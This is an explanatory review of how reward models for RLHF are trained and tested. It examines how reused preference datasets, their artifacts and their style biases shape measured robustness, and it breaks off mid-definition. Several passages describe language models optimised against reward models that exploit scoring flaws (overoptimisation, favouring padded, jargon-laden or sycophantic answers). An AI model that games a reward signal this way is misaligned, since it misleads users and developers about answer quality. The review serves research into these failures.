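# How much of measured reward model robustness reflects the quirks of a few preference datasets

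## What is a reward model, and how is its robustness measured?

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, which should be higher for better answers. AI developers use these numbers to train chatbots and other language models, a practice called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The network learns to score answers from a preference dataset, which contains prompts with two answers each, one of them marked as better by a person or another language model. These judgments are expensive to collect, so much public research uses the same few datasets both to train reward models and to test them.

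A reward model is robust to the extent that its judgments hold when answers of the same quality differ in wording, style or source, or come from a different dataset. Developers care about this because training pushes a language model towards whatever answers the reward model scores highest, including those it scores highly by mistake.

### From a preference pair to a trained language model

Lambert gives a typical preference pair in *Lecture 2* of a course on RLHF. The prompt asks for one sentence on why the sky is blue. The chosen answer names Rayleigh scattering and explains that air scatters short wavelengths more than long ones. The rejected answer says the colour comes from light interacting with "the atmosphere and stuff". The label records which answer was chosen but not the reason.

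Turning such labels into scores takes an assumption about how scores relate to choices. The standard one is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952. Write s(A) and s(B) for the scores of two answers to the same prompt. The probability that a judge prefers A is then

P(A over B) = exp(s(A)) / (exp(s(A)) + exp(s(B))) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(s(A) − s(B))))

Suppose A scores 2.0 and B scores 1.0. Since exp(2.0) is about 7.39 and exp(1.0) about 2.72, the probability that A is preferred is 7.39 / 10.11, or about 0.73. Scores of 102 and 101 give the same probability because the formula depends only on the difference between the scores, so a single score has no meaning on its own.

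To build the reward model, developers usually take an existing language model and add a final layer that outputs one number at the end of the answer. They then adjust the network to reduce the average, over all pairs, of

loss = −log P(chosen over rejected)

In the example, the loss is 0.31 if the label favours A and 1.31 if it favours B. The gradient of the loss with respect to the gap between the two scores has a magnitude of 0.27 in the first case and 0.73 in the second. A label that contradicts the current scores therefore has almost three times as strong an effect on the network's update as one that agrees with them, whether or not the label is right.

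*What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) proves that when the chosen and rejected answers to a prompt arise independently of each other, the score this procedure recovers for an answer is the logarithm of the ratio of its probability among chosen answers to its probability among rejected ones. Quality does not appear in that expression. By the same logic, a phrase that is common in chosen answers and rare in rejected ones will tend to earn a high score, whatever the reason for the difference. When no set of scores fits the data exactly, training finds the closest fit, giving more weight to pairs that the dataset compares often.

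A reward model can steer a language model in two main ways. In best-of-N sampling, the language model writes N answers to a prompt and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. (The same name also refers to a test format in which one right answer must outscore several wrong ones.) In reinforcement learning, training changes the language model itself so that its answers score higher on average. Developers usually subtract a penalty proportional to the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the model being trained and the starting model, which measures how far their probability distributions differ. Both methods favour answers with unusually high scores, and these may look little like anything in the preference dataset.

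### What goes into a preference dataset

Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *What’s In My Human Feedback?*, write the making of a preference dataset as a product of three probabilities:

Pr(prompt) × Pr(two answers, given the prompt) × Pr(label, given the prompt and answers)

Each factor stands for a choice that somebody made, and each can leave a trace that has nothing to do with quality.

The choice of prompts affects the learned scores indirectly. Both answers in a pair share a prompt, so any part of the score that depends only on the prompt cancels out of the loss. But the prompts determine the inputs on which the data constrain the scores. If nearly every prompt asks for a short fact, the better answer will usually be the shorter one, and the data will contain little that could separate quality from brevity.

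Next, the dataset's makers choose which answers annotators will compare, and this choice affects what the labels are about. Movva and colleagues describe two datasets, PRISM and Community Alignment, whose annotators got the same instruction to start conversations about values. PRISM's answers came from 21 language models, and the pairs differ mostly in style, tone and willingness to answer. Community Alignment's answers came from a single model that was asked for four answers with diverse values, and they differ in content.

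Preference labels also depend on the rating scale and the instructions labellers receive. In *Lecture 8* of the same course, Lambert contrasts a five-point scale, whose neutral middle lets labellers call two answers about the same, with an eight-point scale that makes them prefer one. Most developers reduce ratings from either scale to chosen and rejected before training. When a labeller has to pick between two equally good answers, length or layout may well decide the label. Companies also give labellers pages of instructions, which outsiders normally never see.

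### How researchers measure robustness

Most robustness figures rest on pairwise accuracy, the share of test pairs in which the reward model scores the chosen answer higher. Random guessing gives 50%. The baseline is lower in best-of-N tests. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) mostly uses sets of four answers with one right answer, so guessing gives 25%. Accuracy doesn't depend on the size of the gap between scores, so a win by 0.01 counts as much as a win by 5.

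The easiest measurement is accuracy on held-out pairs, which the researchers set aside from the dataset before training. High accuracy shows that the reward model can predict this dataset's labels on pairs outside its training data, but not how it does so. If the labellers tended to prefer long answers, long answers will also tend to win in the held-out pairs, and a reward model that does little more than measure length will score well.

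Measuring accuracy on a different dataset removes some of that protection. Le, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, trained reward models on one of three helpfulness datasets and tested them on all three. The models learned from labels produced by a smaller model, and were judged by how much their accuracy improved on that smaller model's. For one of them, transfer depended on the test dataset, as it gained 1.7 percentage points on the dataset it was trained on, 5.8 on another and only 0.6 on the third.

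A drop in performance on another dataset is hard to interpret because prompts, answer styles, labelling procedures and the labellers' standards all change at once. Le and colleagues state that their experiments do not separate these factors. The reward model may have learned an artifact, a feature that predicts the label only because of how the dataset was made. Or the other dataset's labellers may have wanted something different, in which case a reward model that accurately reflects its training labels should do worse.

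Editing the test pairs avoids that ambiguity, because the edits should not change which answer is better. *reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) applied 28 kinds of edit to an existing test collection, including paraphrasing text, adding typos, putting spaces around punctuation marks, and wrapping prompts and answers in rows of quotation marks. For a reward model trained in the standard way, accuracy on ordinary chat pairs fell from 93.6% to 78.3%.

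Such a drop is good evidence of brittleness when the edits preserve meaning, which typos and automatic paraphrases sometimes do not. A small drop is weaker evidence of robustness. A reward model that ranked answers purely by length would make the same errors before and after any edit that left lengths unchanged, so its accuracy would not drop. Final accuracy matters as well as the size of the drop. Wu and colleagues also trained a model to give paraphrases similar scores. Its accuracy on the same kind of pairs started lower, at 90.5%, but fell by only 7.9 points and finished ahead, at 82.6%.

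The remaining measurement comes closest to actual use. Researchers optimise a language model against the score, by best-of-N or reinforcement learning, and then judge the answers that come out. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, did this with a large "gold" reward model standing in for people. The gold model labelled pairs, smaller reward models trained on those labels, and the gold model then graded the optimised answers. As optimisation went on, the gold score first rose and then fell. For best-of-N they fitted the curve

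gold score = d × (α − β × d)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, and α and β depend on the reward model and its data. The peak lies at d = α / 2β, and beyond it a higher score from the small model goes with worse answers. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how the height of the peak depends on the number of comparisons. With a gold model again in place of people, it grew roughly in line with the square root of the logarithm of that number. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises that quantity only from about 2.5 to 3.6.

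In these two experiments, the same gold model labels the training pairs and grades the results, and the training answers come from the kind of language model being optimised, so there are no annotators with odd habits and no mismatch between dataset and use. Gao and colleagues still saw the gold score fall. The experiments were not designed to study dataset quirks, but they show that part of what goes wrong under optimisation comes from limited data and imperfect fitting, which a faultless dataset of the same size would not fix.

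Outside such set-ups, the measurement has its own problems. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper and colleagues, 2023) points out that it is expensive and noisy, and that the result may depend on incidental choices in the reinforcement learning. When people grade the final answers, human approval is both the training signal and the test, so a flaw that fools labellers can fool graders too. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2024) notes that a bad result also doesn't show whether the reward model or the optimisation was at fault.

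Since optimisation takes so much compute, most researchers report accuracy and hope that it predicts the outcome. How well it does varies widely between studies. Malik and colleagues scored 113 reward models on their test and found that the scores had a correlation of 0.87 with the quality of best-of-16 answers. Wen and colleagues trained ten reward models on data with different shares of flipped labels and treated each in turn as the ground truth for the others. Accuracy and outcome had a rank correlation of about 0.75 under best-of-N and 0.61 under reinforcement learning. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) ran reinforcement learning with 13 varied reward models on four language models and found correlations that were below 0.4 and sometimes negative.

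The method of optimisation probably explains much of this spread. Best-of-N only picks among answers that the language model would have written anyway, while reinforcement learning changes what it writes. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) observe in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that during this training the reward model scores only the training prompts and the language model's current answers, which can be very different from any test collection. Shang and colleagues add that errors differ in their effects. A wrong score for an answer that the language model almost never writes does almost no harm, and too low a score for a mediocre answer can even help by keeping the language model from settling on it. Accuracy, which Lambert calls "a proxy for a proxy", counts all these errors alike.

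### Where the dataset gets into the figure

The most obvious way dataset quirks affect measured robustness is through training. Wu and colleagues note that reward models usually learn from small datasets, which makes it easy to fit stylistic quirks such as a surplus of long answers among the chosen ones. A language model optimised against the reward model will then exploit the quirk. A study that reports this as a weakness of reward models may have found a weakness of one dataset, since the same network trained on other preference pairs might not have it.

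The test is also a dataset, with its own prompts, answers and labels. In the mathematics pairs of the collection that Wu and colleagues edited, every chosen answer put its final result in a box and every rejected answer put it under a heading. Swapping the two formats cut accuracy from above 95% to as little as 73%, so some of the original accuracy came from layout. Test prompts or answers may also overlap with the training data. This overlap, known as contamination, raises accuracy without improving the model's judgment. If the training data and the test share an artifact, a model can also score well by relying on it instead of judging the answers.

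Preference datasets also affect measured robustness less visibly, by influencing which failures researchers study. Movva and colleagues observe that a dataset can only measure a preference for features on which its paired answers differ. If no pair contrasts a confident wrong answer with a hesitant right one, the data cannot reveal a bias towards confidence, and researchers who look for biases in those data have no reason to test for it. They may instead test repeatedly for the biases that a familiar dataset happens to show, and count a model that passes as robust.

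How much of reward models' measured robustness, and of the reported gains in it, comes from the few datasets researchers use to train and test them?

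## Which preference datasets does reward-model research reuse?

*Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (Shen, Sharma and Qin, 2024) compares four public preference datasets, chosen because earlier papers had used them often: HH-RLHF, UltraFeedback, PKU-SafeRLHF and votes from the website LMArena. *When Data Is the Algorithm* (Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) chose five datasets for the same reason, to study methods that train a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. Only UltraFeedback appears in both papers' selections. Researchers also use other preference datasets, but many of these are mixtures of existing ones.

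### The main datasets

Anthropic published HH-RLHF (HH stands for "helpful" and "harmless") in 2022. Crowdworkers talked with Anthropic's language models, received two answers at a time and marked one as better, which produced about 170,000 pairs. Both answers in a pair come from the same family of models, and Shen and colleagues found them much more alike than the paired answers in UltraFeedback.

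Stanford Human Preferences (SHP), also from 2022, contains roughly 385,000 pairs of comments, each pair from the same Reddit post. The labels come from Reddit users' votes, and no language model is involved. The chosen comment has the higher score despite being posted later, so its advantage isn't due to being visible for longer.

Researchers at Peking University built PKU-SafeRLHF, first released in 2023, around prompts that invite harmful answers. The answers come from Alpaca, an early family of open language models. Labellers decide separately which answer is more helpful and which is safer, so the same pair can have opposite labels. An early release of about 30,000 pairs is still widely used.

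LMArena, which began in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, collects votes from its visitors. They write their own prompts, read answers from two unnamed language models and pick a winner. The first public set held about 33,000 of these comparisons. Some 16,000 of the votes make up a test called PPE Preference.

UltraFeedback (2023) uses GPT-4 instead of human labellers. It gathered about 64,000 prompts from existing datasets, collected answers to each from four language models, and used GPT-4 to score them. Four answers form six pairs, so these prompts yield up to 384,000 pairs. Some researchers use nearly all of them and others use only one pair per prompt, so the dataset's size varies widely between papers.

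Nvidia's HelpSteer2 (2024) is far smaller, with about 10,000 pairs. Most of its prompts come from ShareGPT, a site where people posted their conversations with ChatGPT. The answers come from six language models and from people. Human labellers rated every answer for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, and the answer rated more helpful usually becomes the chosen one. HelpSteer3 (2025) has about 40,000 human-labelled pairs and adds programming tasks and languages other than English.

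Skywork-Reward-Preference-80K (Skywork-80K) is the newest of the established training sets from 2024. The Chinese company Skywork AI assembled its 81,973 pairs entirely from public data (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2024, *Skywork-Reward*).

### Mixtures and what they share

Preference 700K, which a group called RLHFlow put together in 2024, shows how much a new name can hide. Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *RRM*, list the number of pairs from each source:

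| Source of Preference 700K | Pairs |
|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 340,025 |
| UltraInteract | 161,927 |
| HH-RLHF, helpful part | 115,396 |
| SHP | 93,301 |
| HelpSteer (the first version) | 37,131 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 26,874 |
| Distilabel-Capybara | 14,811 |
| Distilabel-Orca | 6,926 |

These figures add up to 796,391. The total in use is lower because RLHFlow dropped pairs whose answers had similar scores, reasoning that their labels were more likely to be wrong. UltraFeedback accounts for 43% of the sum, and UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF together account for 57%. Testing a method on both UltraFeedback and Preference 700K therefore largely repeats the same test.

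Unified-Feedback, another large mixture, also contains HH-RLHF, UltraFeedback and LMArena votes. The Allen Institute for AI reuses prompts from UltraFeedback in the preference mixes for its Tulu 3 and OLMo 2 language models, but pairs them with newly generated answers and new labels.

Skywork-80K includes 7,221 pairs from HelpSteer2, 8,504 from OffsetBias and 6,709 from WildGuardMix, but none directly from HH-RLHF or UltraFeedback. OffsetBias was designed to counter known biases of reward models, and WildGuardMix is a safety dataset. From WildGuardMix, Liu, Zeng and colleagues kept only adversarial pairs that an earlier version of their reward model already ranked correctly, because training on all the adversarial pairs had hurt its performance elsewhere.

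The remaining 59,539 pairs, or 73%, come from the Magpie datasets, in which language models wrote everything. Given only the marker that opens a user's turn, a Llama chat model wrote a plausible user question and then answers to it. A reward model called ArmoRM scored five answers to each question, and the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring became the chosen and rejected answers. The Skywork team then selected pairs by ArmoRM's scores, taking the top 30% in mathematics and in programming and the top 10% of everything else. Mathematics makes up half of the selected pairs.

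*Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reports that ArmoRM was trained on Preference 700K. So the labels in UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF influenced the scores that decided nearly three quarters of the labels in Skywork-80K. It is hard to tell how many of the older datasets' quirks carried over, but ArmoRM has at least one of its own. It often scored answers from a Llama model with 8 billion parameters above those from models with 70 billion. The Skywork team suspected a rating bias and manually subtracted 0.1 from the scores of the smaller model's answers before choosing pairs, but did not try to find the best size for this correction.

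The same team later started from Skywork-80K to build SynPref-40M, a collection of 40 million pairs from more than 40 public sources, and drew on Preference 700K in the next stage. Language models wrote prompts or answers in more than 99% of the pairs in SynPref-40M. The share is probably similar in public preference data generally, since the team gathered whatever public pairs the licences allowed.

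Inherited judgments can also affect checks of dataset quality. Djuhera and colleagues used a reward model called FsfairX to test whether the chosen answers in UltraFeedback and other datasets really were better, and described this as an independent check. But FsfairX was also trained on Preference 700K, so its training data probably included many of the UltraFeedback labels it was checking. They reached similar conclusions with a second reward model, which makes the problem less serious but does not remove it if that model was trained on similar data.

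### Sixteen of the top twenty

RewardBench, a 2024 set of 2,985 test pairs, has a public leaderboard. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues report that 16 of the top 20 models on it "directly or indirectly use the same base model" or were trained on very similar data. They conclude that open preference datasets and reward models had stagnated since September 2024.

The sentence with the count does not list the 20 models or define how similar the data had to be. It cites the team's own 2024 paper for the shared base model, so the team seems to mean a Skywork reward model that other developers trained further. Elsewhere the team cites six works that produced such derivatives, some built on the same base models and others on the same data.

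They also stand to benefit from the claim, because it presents their earlier work as the foundation of the field and describes a problem that their new dataset and models are meant to solve.

Their published results allow a rough check. Of the 24 earlier Bradley–Terry reward models they tested, 11 scored above 92 on RewardBench. Four of the 11 are Skywork models, and another five come from the works that the team cites as derivatives. Nine of 11 is close to the reported proportion, although this check relies on the team's own account of who built on what.

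Even if the count is right, it covers only the top-scoring models on one benchmark, RewardBench, whose leaderboard held 166 reward models at the time. If training on Skywork-80K happens to suit RewardBench, models derived from it will rank near the top regardless of what data other developers use. The Skywork team raised a related doubt in 2024. Filtering Skywork-80K further had raised their larger model's score to 96.3, and adding some discarded pairs had raised it to 96.8, but they did not release these versions, partly because they could not tell whether such scores reflected overfitting. A single developer can also have several entries. The 11 include four Skywork models and three from a series called QRM, so the 16 models do not represent 16 independent decisions to use the same data.

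### The data behind robustness papers

Much robustness research tries to expose or fix a particular failure rather than top a leaderboard. The form of the data varies more across these studies than its source does.

Some researchers use one dataset for both training and testing. Oprea and Bâra (2026), in *Preference learning in shades of gray*, trained ten language models as reward models on HH-RLHF and tested them on other HH-RLHF pairs. Yang, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs*, trained on up to 400,000 pairs from Unified-Feedback and tested on 8,000 held-out pairs. They also tested on three collections with different prompts and answers: RewardBench; HHH-Alignment, which covers helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness; and human judgments of answers to the questions in MT-Bench, a test for chatbots.

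Robustness can also be studied without training a new reward model. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) used four existing ones, two of them from the Skywork-Reward-V2 series. The researchers reworded answers, or added short phrases to them, in 2,312 HH-RLHF test pairs and in pairs based on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions.

In *DynaCF*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) trained on HelpSteer3 instead. They tested on RewardBench, RewardBench 2 and RM-Bench, whose pairs set small differences in content against differences in style.

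The table covers these papers and four others from this section.

| Paper | Training data | Test data | Failure addressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shen and colleagues, 2024 | HH-RLHF, UltraFeedback, LMArena votes and PKU-SafeRLHF, separately | Held-out pairs; RewardBench | Label noise |
| Yang and colleagues, 2024 | Unified-Feedback | Held-out pairs; HHH-Alignment; MT-Bench; RewardBench | Poor generalisation; over-optimisation |
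| Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2024 | Preference 700K | RewardBench | Reliance on length and format |
| Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2024 | Skywork-80K | RewardBench | Noisy preference data |
| Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025 | SynPref-40M | RewardBench; RewardBench 2; RM-Bench; four others | Brittleness across tests; style bias |
| Oprea and Bâra, 2026 | HH-RLHF | HH-RLHF | Length and other surface biases |
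| *Preference Instability in Reward Models*, 2026 | Existing models, two of them Skywork | HH-RLHF; TruthfulQA; RewardBench 2 | Preferences that flip when the wording changes |
| Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026 | HelpSteer3 | RM-Bench; RewardBench; RewardBench 2 | Reliance on surface cues |

Seven of the eight papers rely on HH-RLHF, UltraFeedback or a Skywork set. Three use HH-RLHF directly, two use it as part of a mixture, and two come from the Skywork team. *DynaCF* does not train on any of these datasets, but the published models in its main comparison are two Skywork models and URM, which the Skywork team considers a derivative of its work.

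This sample is small, and a systematic search could well produce a lower share. Without the two Skywork papers, the count is five of six. The sample also leans towards researchers who helped make the data they use. These include the Skywork team and one researcher behind *RRM*, who had worked on Preference 700K. The tests are as concentrated as the training sets, since every paper except Oprea and Bâra's uses RewardBench or its successor.

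### Why researchers reuse the same data

Collecting new preference pairs takes money and, above all, time. For *Skywork-Reward-V2*, fewer than 20 annotators produced 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week over about nine months, at an estimated 10 to 70 cents per pair. At those rates, a new human-labelled dataset the size of Skywork-80K would cost $8,000 to $56,000 and take the same team 27 to 40 weeks. The true cost may be higher, since some of the researchers labelled pairs without pay. The team also tried generating new answers to the prompts it had collected, but stopped because its budget didn't cover the number it needed.

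Licences narrow the choice further. The Skywork team included only pairs whose terms allowed redistribution, and anyone who publishes a mixture faces the same limit. Researchers can therefore end up reusing a permissively licensed dataset in successive mixtures because a better one has stricter terms.

The scientific reason for reuse is that shared data make results comparable. *Skywork-Reward* trained the same language model on the same pairs with eight different loss functions. The ordinary Bradley–Terry loss scored highest on RewardBench, at 93.8, and the other seven scored between 87.6 and 93.7. If each loss had been used with a different dataset, nobody could have separated the effect of the loss from that of the data. Public data also allow outsiders to find mistakes. For example, the maintainers of RewardBench warned the Skywork team that some prompts in their dataset might overlap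 with the test.

A comparison on one dataset can only rank methods for that dataset. Five of the seven alternative losses scored within a point of the winner, so a different set of preference pairs might easily have changed the order. Shen and colleagues and Djuhera and colleagues both chose datasets because others already used them. That is sensible for a study of common practice, but it also makes those datasets even more common.

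All of this describes public research. Leading AI companies train on private preference data, and Djuhera and colleagues attribute the secrecy to licensing and intellectual property. Shen and colleagues note that technical reports on new language models stress the quality of this data but give few or no details about it. An older exception is Llama 2, from 2023, whose reward models Meta trained on about 1.5 million public pairs, many from the question-and-answer network Stack Exchange, and 1.4 million pairs of its own. A company's reward model may share some of its data with public research, but the counts above cannot show how much.

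## What artifacts do these datasets contain, and do reward models learn them?

Many of the top-scoring public reward models were trained on Skywork-80K, and about 30% of that dataset comes from a source with an artifact that a text search can find. The source, magpie_ultra, covers mainly mathematics and programming. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) noticed in *RM-R1* that its rejected answers consistently contain a formatting marker that opens a new turn in a conversation, while its chosen answers do not. The chosen answers are also typically a single reply, whereas the rejected ones run over several turns.

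Most likely, the language model that wrote this material sometimes continued past the end of its answer and wrote the user's next message. A careful judge would also mark down an answer that turns into an imaginary conversation, so many of these labels may well be right. But a reward model can reproduce them without using the mathematics or the code.

Suppose a reward model subtracts 5 points from any answer with the marker and otherwise gives every answer the same score. On each magpie_ultra pair, the Bradley–Terry formula gives the chosen answer a probability of 1 / (1 + exp(−5)), or 0.993, and the loss is 0.007. The gradient of the loss with respect to the score gap also has a magnitude of 0.007, compared with 0.5 for a pair whose answers have equal scores. Once the model has learned to penalize the marker, these pairs hardly change its weights, so it learns little from them about correct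 proofs or working programs.

The same rule also raises accuracy on held-out pairs. If 30% of them come from magpie_ultra, a model that checks for the marker and guesses on the rest would score 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.5, or 65%. If it judged the other pairs with 80% accuracy instead of guessing, it would score 86%.

Chen and colleagues left out magpie_ultra when they trained their own models, but did not test whether existing reward models had learned to respond to the marker. Their results don't isolate the effect of the removal, because they also added 18,000 pairs from two other datasets and trained their models to write out their reasoning before judging. Few benchmark answers are likely to contain the marker, so its main harm is probably wasted training data. This doesn't settle whether reward models learn artifacts that do affect their judgments, and most artifacts are harder to find than a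 stray marker.

### Separating quality from artifacts

In *RRM*, Liu and colleagues propose a way to look for artifacts without naming them in advance. They assume that two quantities determine how likely a label is:

P(label | prompt, answers) = P(label | S, A)

S depends on the prompt and both answers, and measures how much better one answer meets the request than the other. A depends only on the answers and covers length, bold type, bullet points, stock phrases and anything else a reader could compare without seeing the prompt. The paper treats any effect of A on the label as an artifact.

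Ordinary preference pairs cannot always separate the two, because both answers respond to the same prompt. Suppose the log-odds of a label are b × S + c × A, and A is perfectly correlated with S. A model that puts all its weight on A then fits the data as well as one that puts all its weight on S. The correlation is weaker in real datasets, but the problem remains.

Liu and colleagues found that around 60% of chosen answers in Preference 700K are longer than the rejected ones, so a model could get about 60% of the pairs right by always picking the longer answer. Chosen answers are longer on average in SHP, HelpSteer and UltraFeedback, which together supply 59% of the pairs in the paper's list of sources.

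A mismatched prompt breaks the link between S and A. Suppose the two answers about why the sky is blue are placed after a request for a pancake recipe. Neither answers the request, so a model that judges how well they meet it should give each a probability of about 0.5. If the model still gives the first answer 0.9, its preference comes from the answers alone. Repeating this over many pairs gives an estimate of how much of a model's preference does not depend on the prompt.

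The researchers also planted an artifact by adding "Sure, here is the response:" to the start of chosen answers with a probability of 10%, then trained an ordinary reward model on the result. They had a language model write 8 or 64 answers to each test prompt, added the phrase to between 5% and 50% of those answers at random, and let the reward model pick the best. The ordinary model picked answers with the phrase more often than a model whose training data also included mismatched pairs. A similar experiment with bold type and an emoji had the same outcome.

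This is unusually clear evidence that reward models learn artifacts. The researchers added the phrase to test answers at random, so it could not be a sign of quality there. The artifact is also easy to learn, because they never added the phrase to a rejected answer in training. Under the log-ratio formula from Pukdee and colleagues, a phrase that appears only in chosen answers can raise the score without limit, while a feature split 60 to 40 between chosen and rejected answers has a much weaker effect.

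The evidence on how much reward models use the prompt is mixed for artifacts that nobody planted. In *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality* (2025), deleting the question and keeping the worked solution changed reward models' scores less than deleting the solution's steps and keeping only the final answer. Reward models can evidently score a solution fairly well without the question, but many human readers could too, because a worked solution often restates the problem.

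In *Poolwise*, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) tested reward models, including two from Skywork, on answers paired with the wrong prompts. The Skywork models' scores fell, so these models do not ignore the prompt altogether. But a reward model could detect that two answers are off topic, lower both scores by 3 points and still rank the longer one first. The test in *RRM* depends on the gap between the two scores, and neither of these experiments shows how that gap changed.

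### Five style features in models trained on Skywork-80K

A more direct approach is to choose a feature, change it and compare the model's reaction with people's. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, did this for five features that are common in text from language models:

- length, meaning extra words that add little
- structure, mainly bulleted and numbered lists
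- jargon
- sycophancy, or excessive agreement with the user
- vagueness, meaning many broad claims instead of a few specific ones

The researchers used 100 questions for each feature. The questions for length, structure and jargon came from LMArena. For sycophancy, they needed questions in which the user expresses an opinion, so they generated them. One asks whether modern art is just lazy compared with classical techniques. The vagueness questions were about research on language processing.

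GPT-4o answered each question, rewrote the answer to strengthen the feature, and then rewrote that version to remove the feature. The researchers compared only the two rewrites, so any traces that rewriting leaves should appear in both and should not affect the comparison.

Three people judged each pair, and the majority verdict counted. Crowdworkers judged the pairs for four of the features. Three of the researchers judged the answers to the vagueness questions because those required expertise.

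The four reward models had between 2 billion and 27 billion parameters, and all were trained on the second version of Skywork-80K. Two were Skywork's own. Bharadwaj and colleagues measured how often the models gave a higher score to the version of a response with the stronger feature, and how often the models' preference differed from the human majority's.

People and reward models agreed best on structure. The models favoured the more structured answer 89.5% of the time, people did so about as often, and the two disagreed on only about 15% of pairs. They differed much more on length, where the models favoured the longer version in 60.1% of pairs and people in 33.7%. For jargon, the figures were 47.5% and 20.9%. The models favoured the vaguer answer about 61% of the time and disagreed with the human verdict on more than half of those pairs. They favoured sycophantic answers no more often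 than people did. Across all five features, the models disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of cases.

The researchers also correlated each feature with the preferences on these pairs. Averaged over the five features, the correlation was +0.36 for the models and −0.12 for people. The researchers describe the features as nearly three times as predictive of the models' preferences as of people's, but this compares only the sizes of the two averages and ignores their opposite signs. The averages also combine structure, which people liked, with features they disliked.

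#### How much the human judgments can support

After the researchers removed ties and three-way splits, 85 to 98 human verdicts remained for each feature. With 89 pairs for length, the 95% margin of error around 33.7% is about 10 percentage points. Sampling error is therefore unlikely to explain the 26-point gap between people and models, and the gap for jargon is just as large.

The verdicts on individual pairs are much less certain. The paper reports an agreement rate that counts a unanimous verdict as 1 and a two-to-one verdict as two thirds, so the lowest possible value is 67%. The rate for length was 71.9%, so the judges were unanimous on only about 16% of the pairs. Three people tossing coins would be unanimous on 25% of the pairs, for an agreement rate of 75%. Judges could also declare a tie, which lowers the rates expected by chance somewhat, but they clearly did not firmly agree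 on which length pairs were exceptions. The same calculation gives unanimous verdicts on 22% of the sycophancy pairs, 42% of the structure pairs and 57% of the vagueness pairs.

So the judgments are good evidence that the models rated padding and jargon more favorably than people did, but weak evidence that a model was wrong about any particular pair, especially for length and sycophancy.

### Did Skywork-80K cause these preferences?

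Bharadwaj and colleagues looked for a cause in 2,500 pairs from the training data. When only one answer was structured, it was chosen 65.5% of the time. When only one answer used jargon, it was chosen 54.4% of the time. The jargon figure is close to an even split. If 500 of the 2,500 pairs differed in jargon, for example, the margin of error would be about 4.4 points, as large as the imbalance.

Human annotators did not make most of these choices, although the paper presents them as human. According to the source list in Liu and colleagues' *Skywork-Reward*, the reward model ArmoRM labelled 73% of the pairs in the first version of Skywork-80K, GPT-4 labelled 10%, and human annotators labelled the remaining 17%. About half of the human-labelled pairs come from WildGuardMix, where annotators judged whether prompts were harmful and whether answers were refusals. The Skywork team turned these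 judgments into preferences by favouring refusals when the prompt was harmful and the other answers when it was harmless. Only the HelpSteer2 pairs, 9% of all pairs, are based on people's ratings of how helpful the answers were. The preference for structure may therefore come mostly from ArmoRM, although the people in the rewriting experiment also preferred structure.

The 65.5% in the data and the models' 89.5% measure different things, so the gap between them doesn't show that training amplified the imbalance, although Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest something similar about the features in general. Suppose a reward model learned exactly the pattern in the data, so that a structured answer has a 65.5% chance of winning when all else is equal. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the structured answer would score log(0.655 / 0.345), or 0.64 points, higher. On test pairs that differ only in structure,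 the model would then favour the structured answer 100% of the time without any amplification. To detect amplification, researchers would need to compare the size of the score difference with the data instead of counting wins.

Length, sycophancy and vagueness are harder to trace to the labels. Their correlations with the training labels were about the same as their correlations with human preference in the rewritten pairs. Since people mostly preferred the shorter version, the training labels apparently did not favour length in any simple way. Skywork-80K includes OffsetBias pairs that target such biases, which makes this less surprising. But the models still scored the longer version higher more often than not.

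Part of the explanation may lie outside the dataset. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which are general language models rather than products of Skywork-80K, judged the same pairs. They differed from people most on length and vagueness. They also preferred the sycophantic answer in roughly 75% to 85% of cases, compared with about 50% for people. When models with such different training share a preference, one preference dataset is unlikely to be its only source. The models may have acquired it from their pretraining text, before any training on preferences.

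The rewriting may also have changed more than one feature at a time. In the paper's published example of a vagueness failure, the specific answer is plain prose, while the vague one is a series of short labelled points. A reward model that rewards structure could score the vague answer higher because of its layout.

Other evidence does point to the data. In RM-Bench's hard pairs, the wrong answer has the more elaborate style. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu and colleagues report that two models trained on Skywork-80K scored 49.3% and 42.1% on these pairs, no better than guessing. The first was built on a Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion parameters. A newer reward model of the same size and family, trained on the team's later data, scored 86.5%. The base model cannot account for this 37-point difference, so it must come from training, where the most obvious change was the data. Bharadwaj and colleagues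 also reduced their models' preference for jargon and vagueness by training them further on pairs that penalised these features, so data can change such preferences, wherever they first came from.

There is fairly strong evidence that reward models trained on Skywork-80K overvalue certain styles. The evidence that they learned these preferences from imbalances in the dataset's labels is strong only for structure, the feature on which people agreed with the models.

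### Traces of how a dataset was collected

Anyone who reads the answers can notice lists and jargon. It is harder to see traces of how a dataset was collected, such as which language models wrote the answers and whom the researchers recruited to judge them. Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, looked for these traces by asking which preference pairs a reward model gets right only if it has seen them in training. They define the memorisation of a pair as

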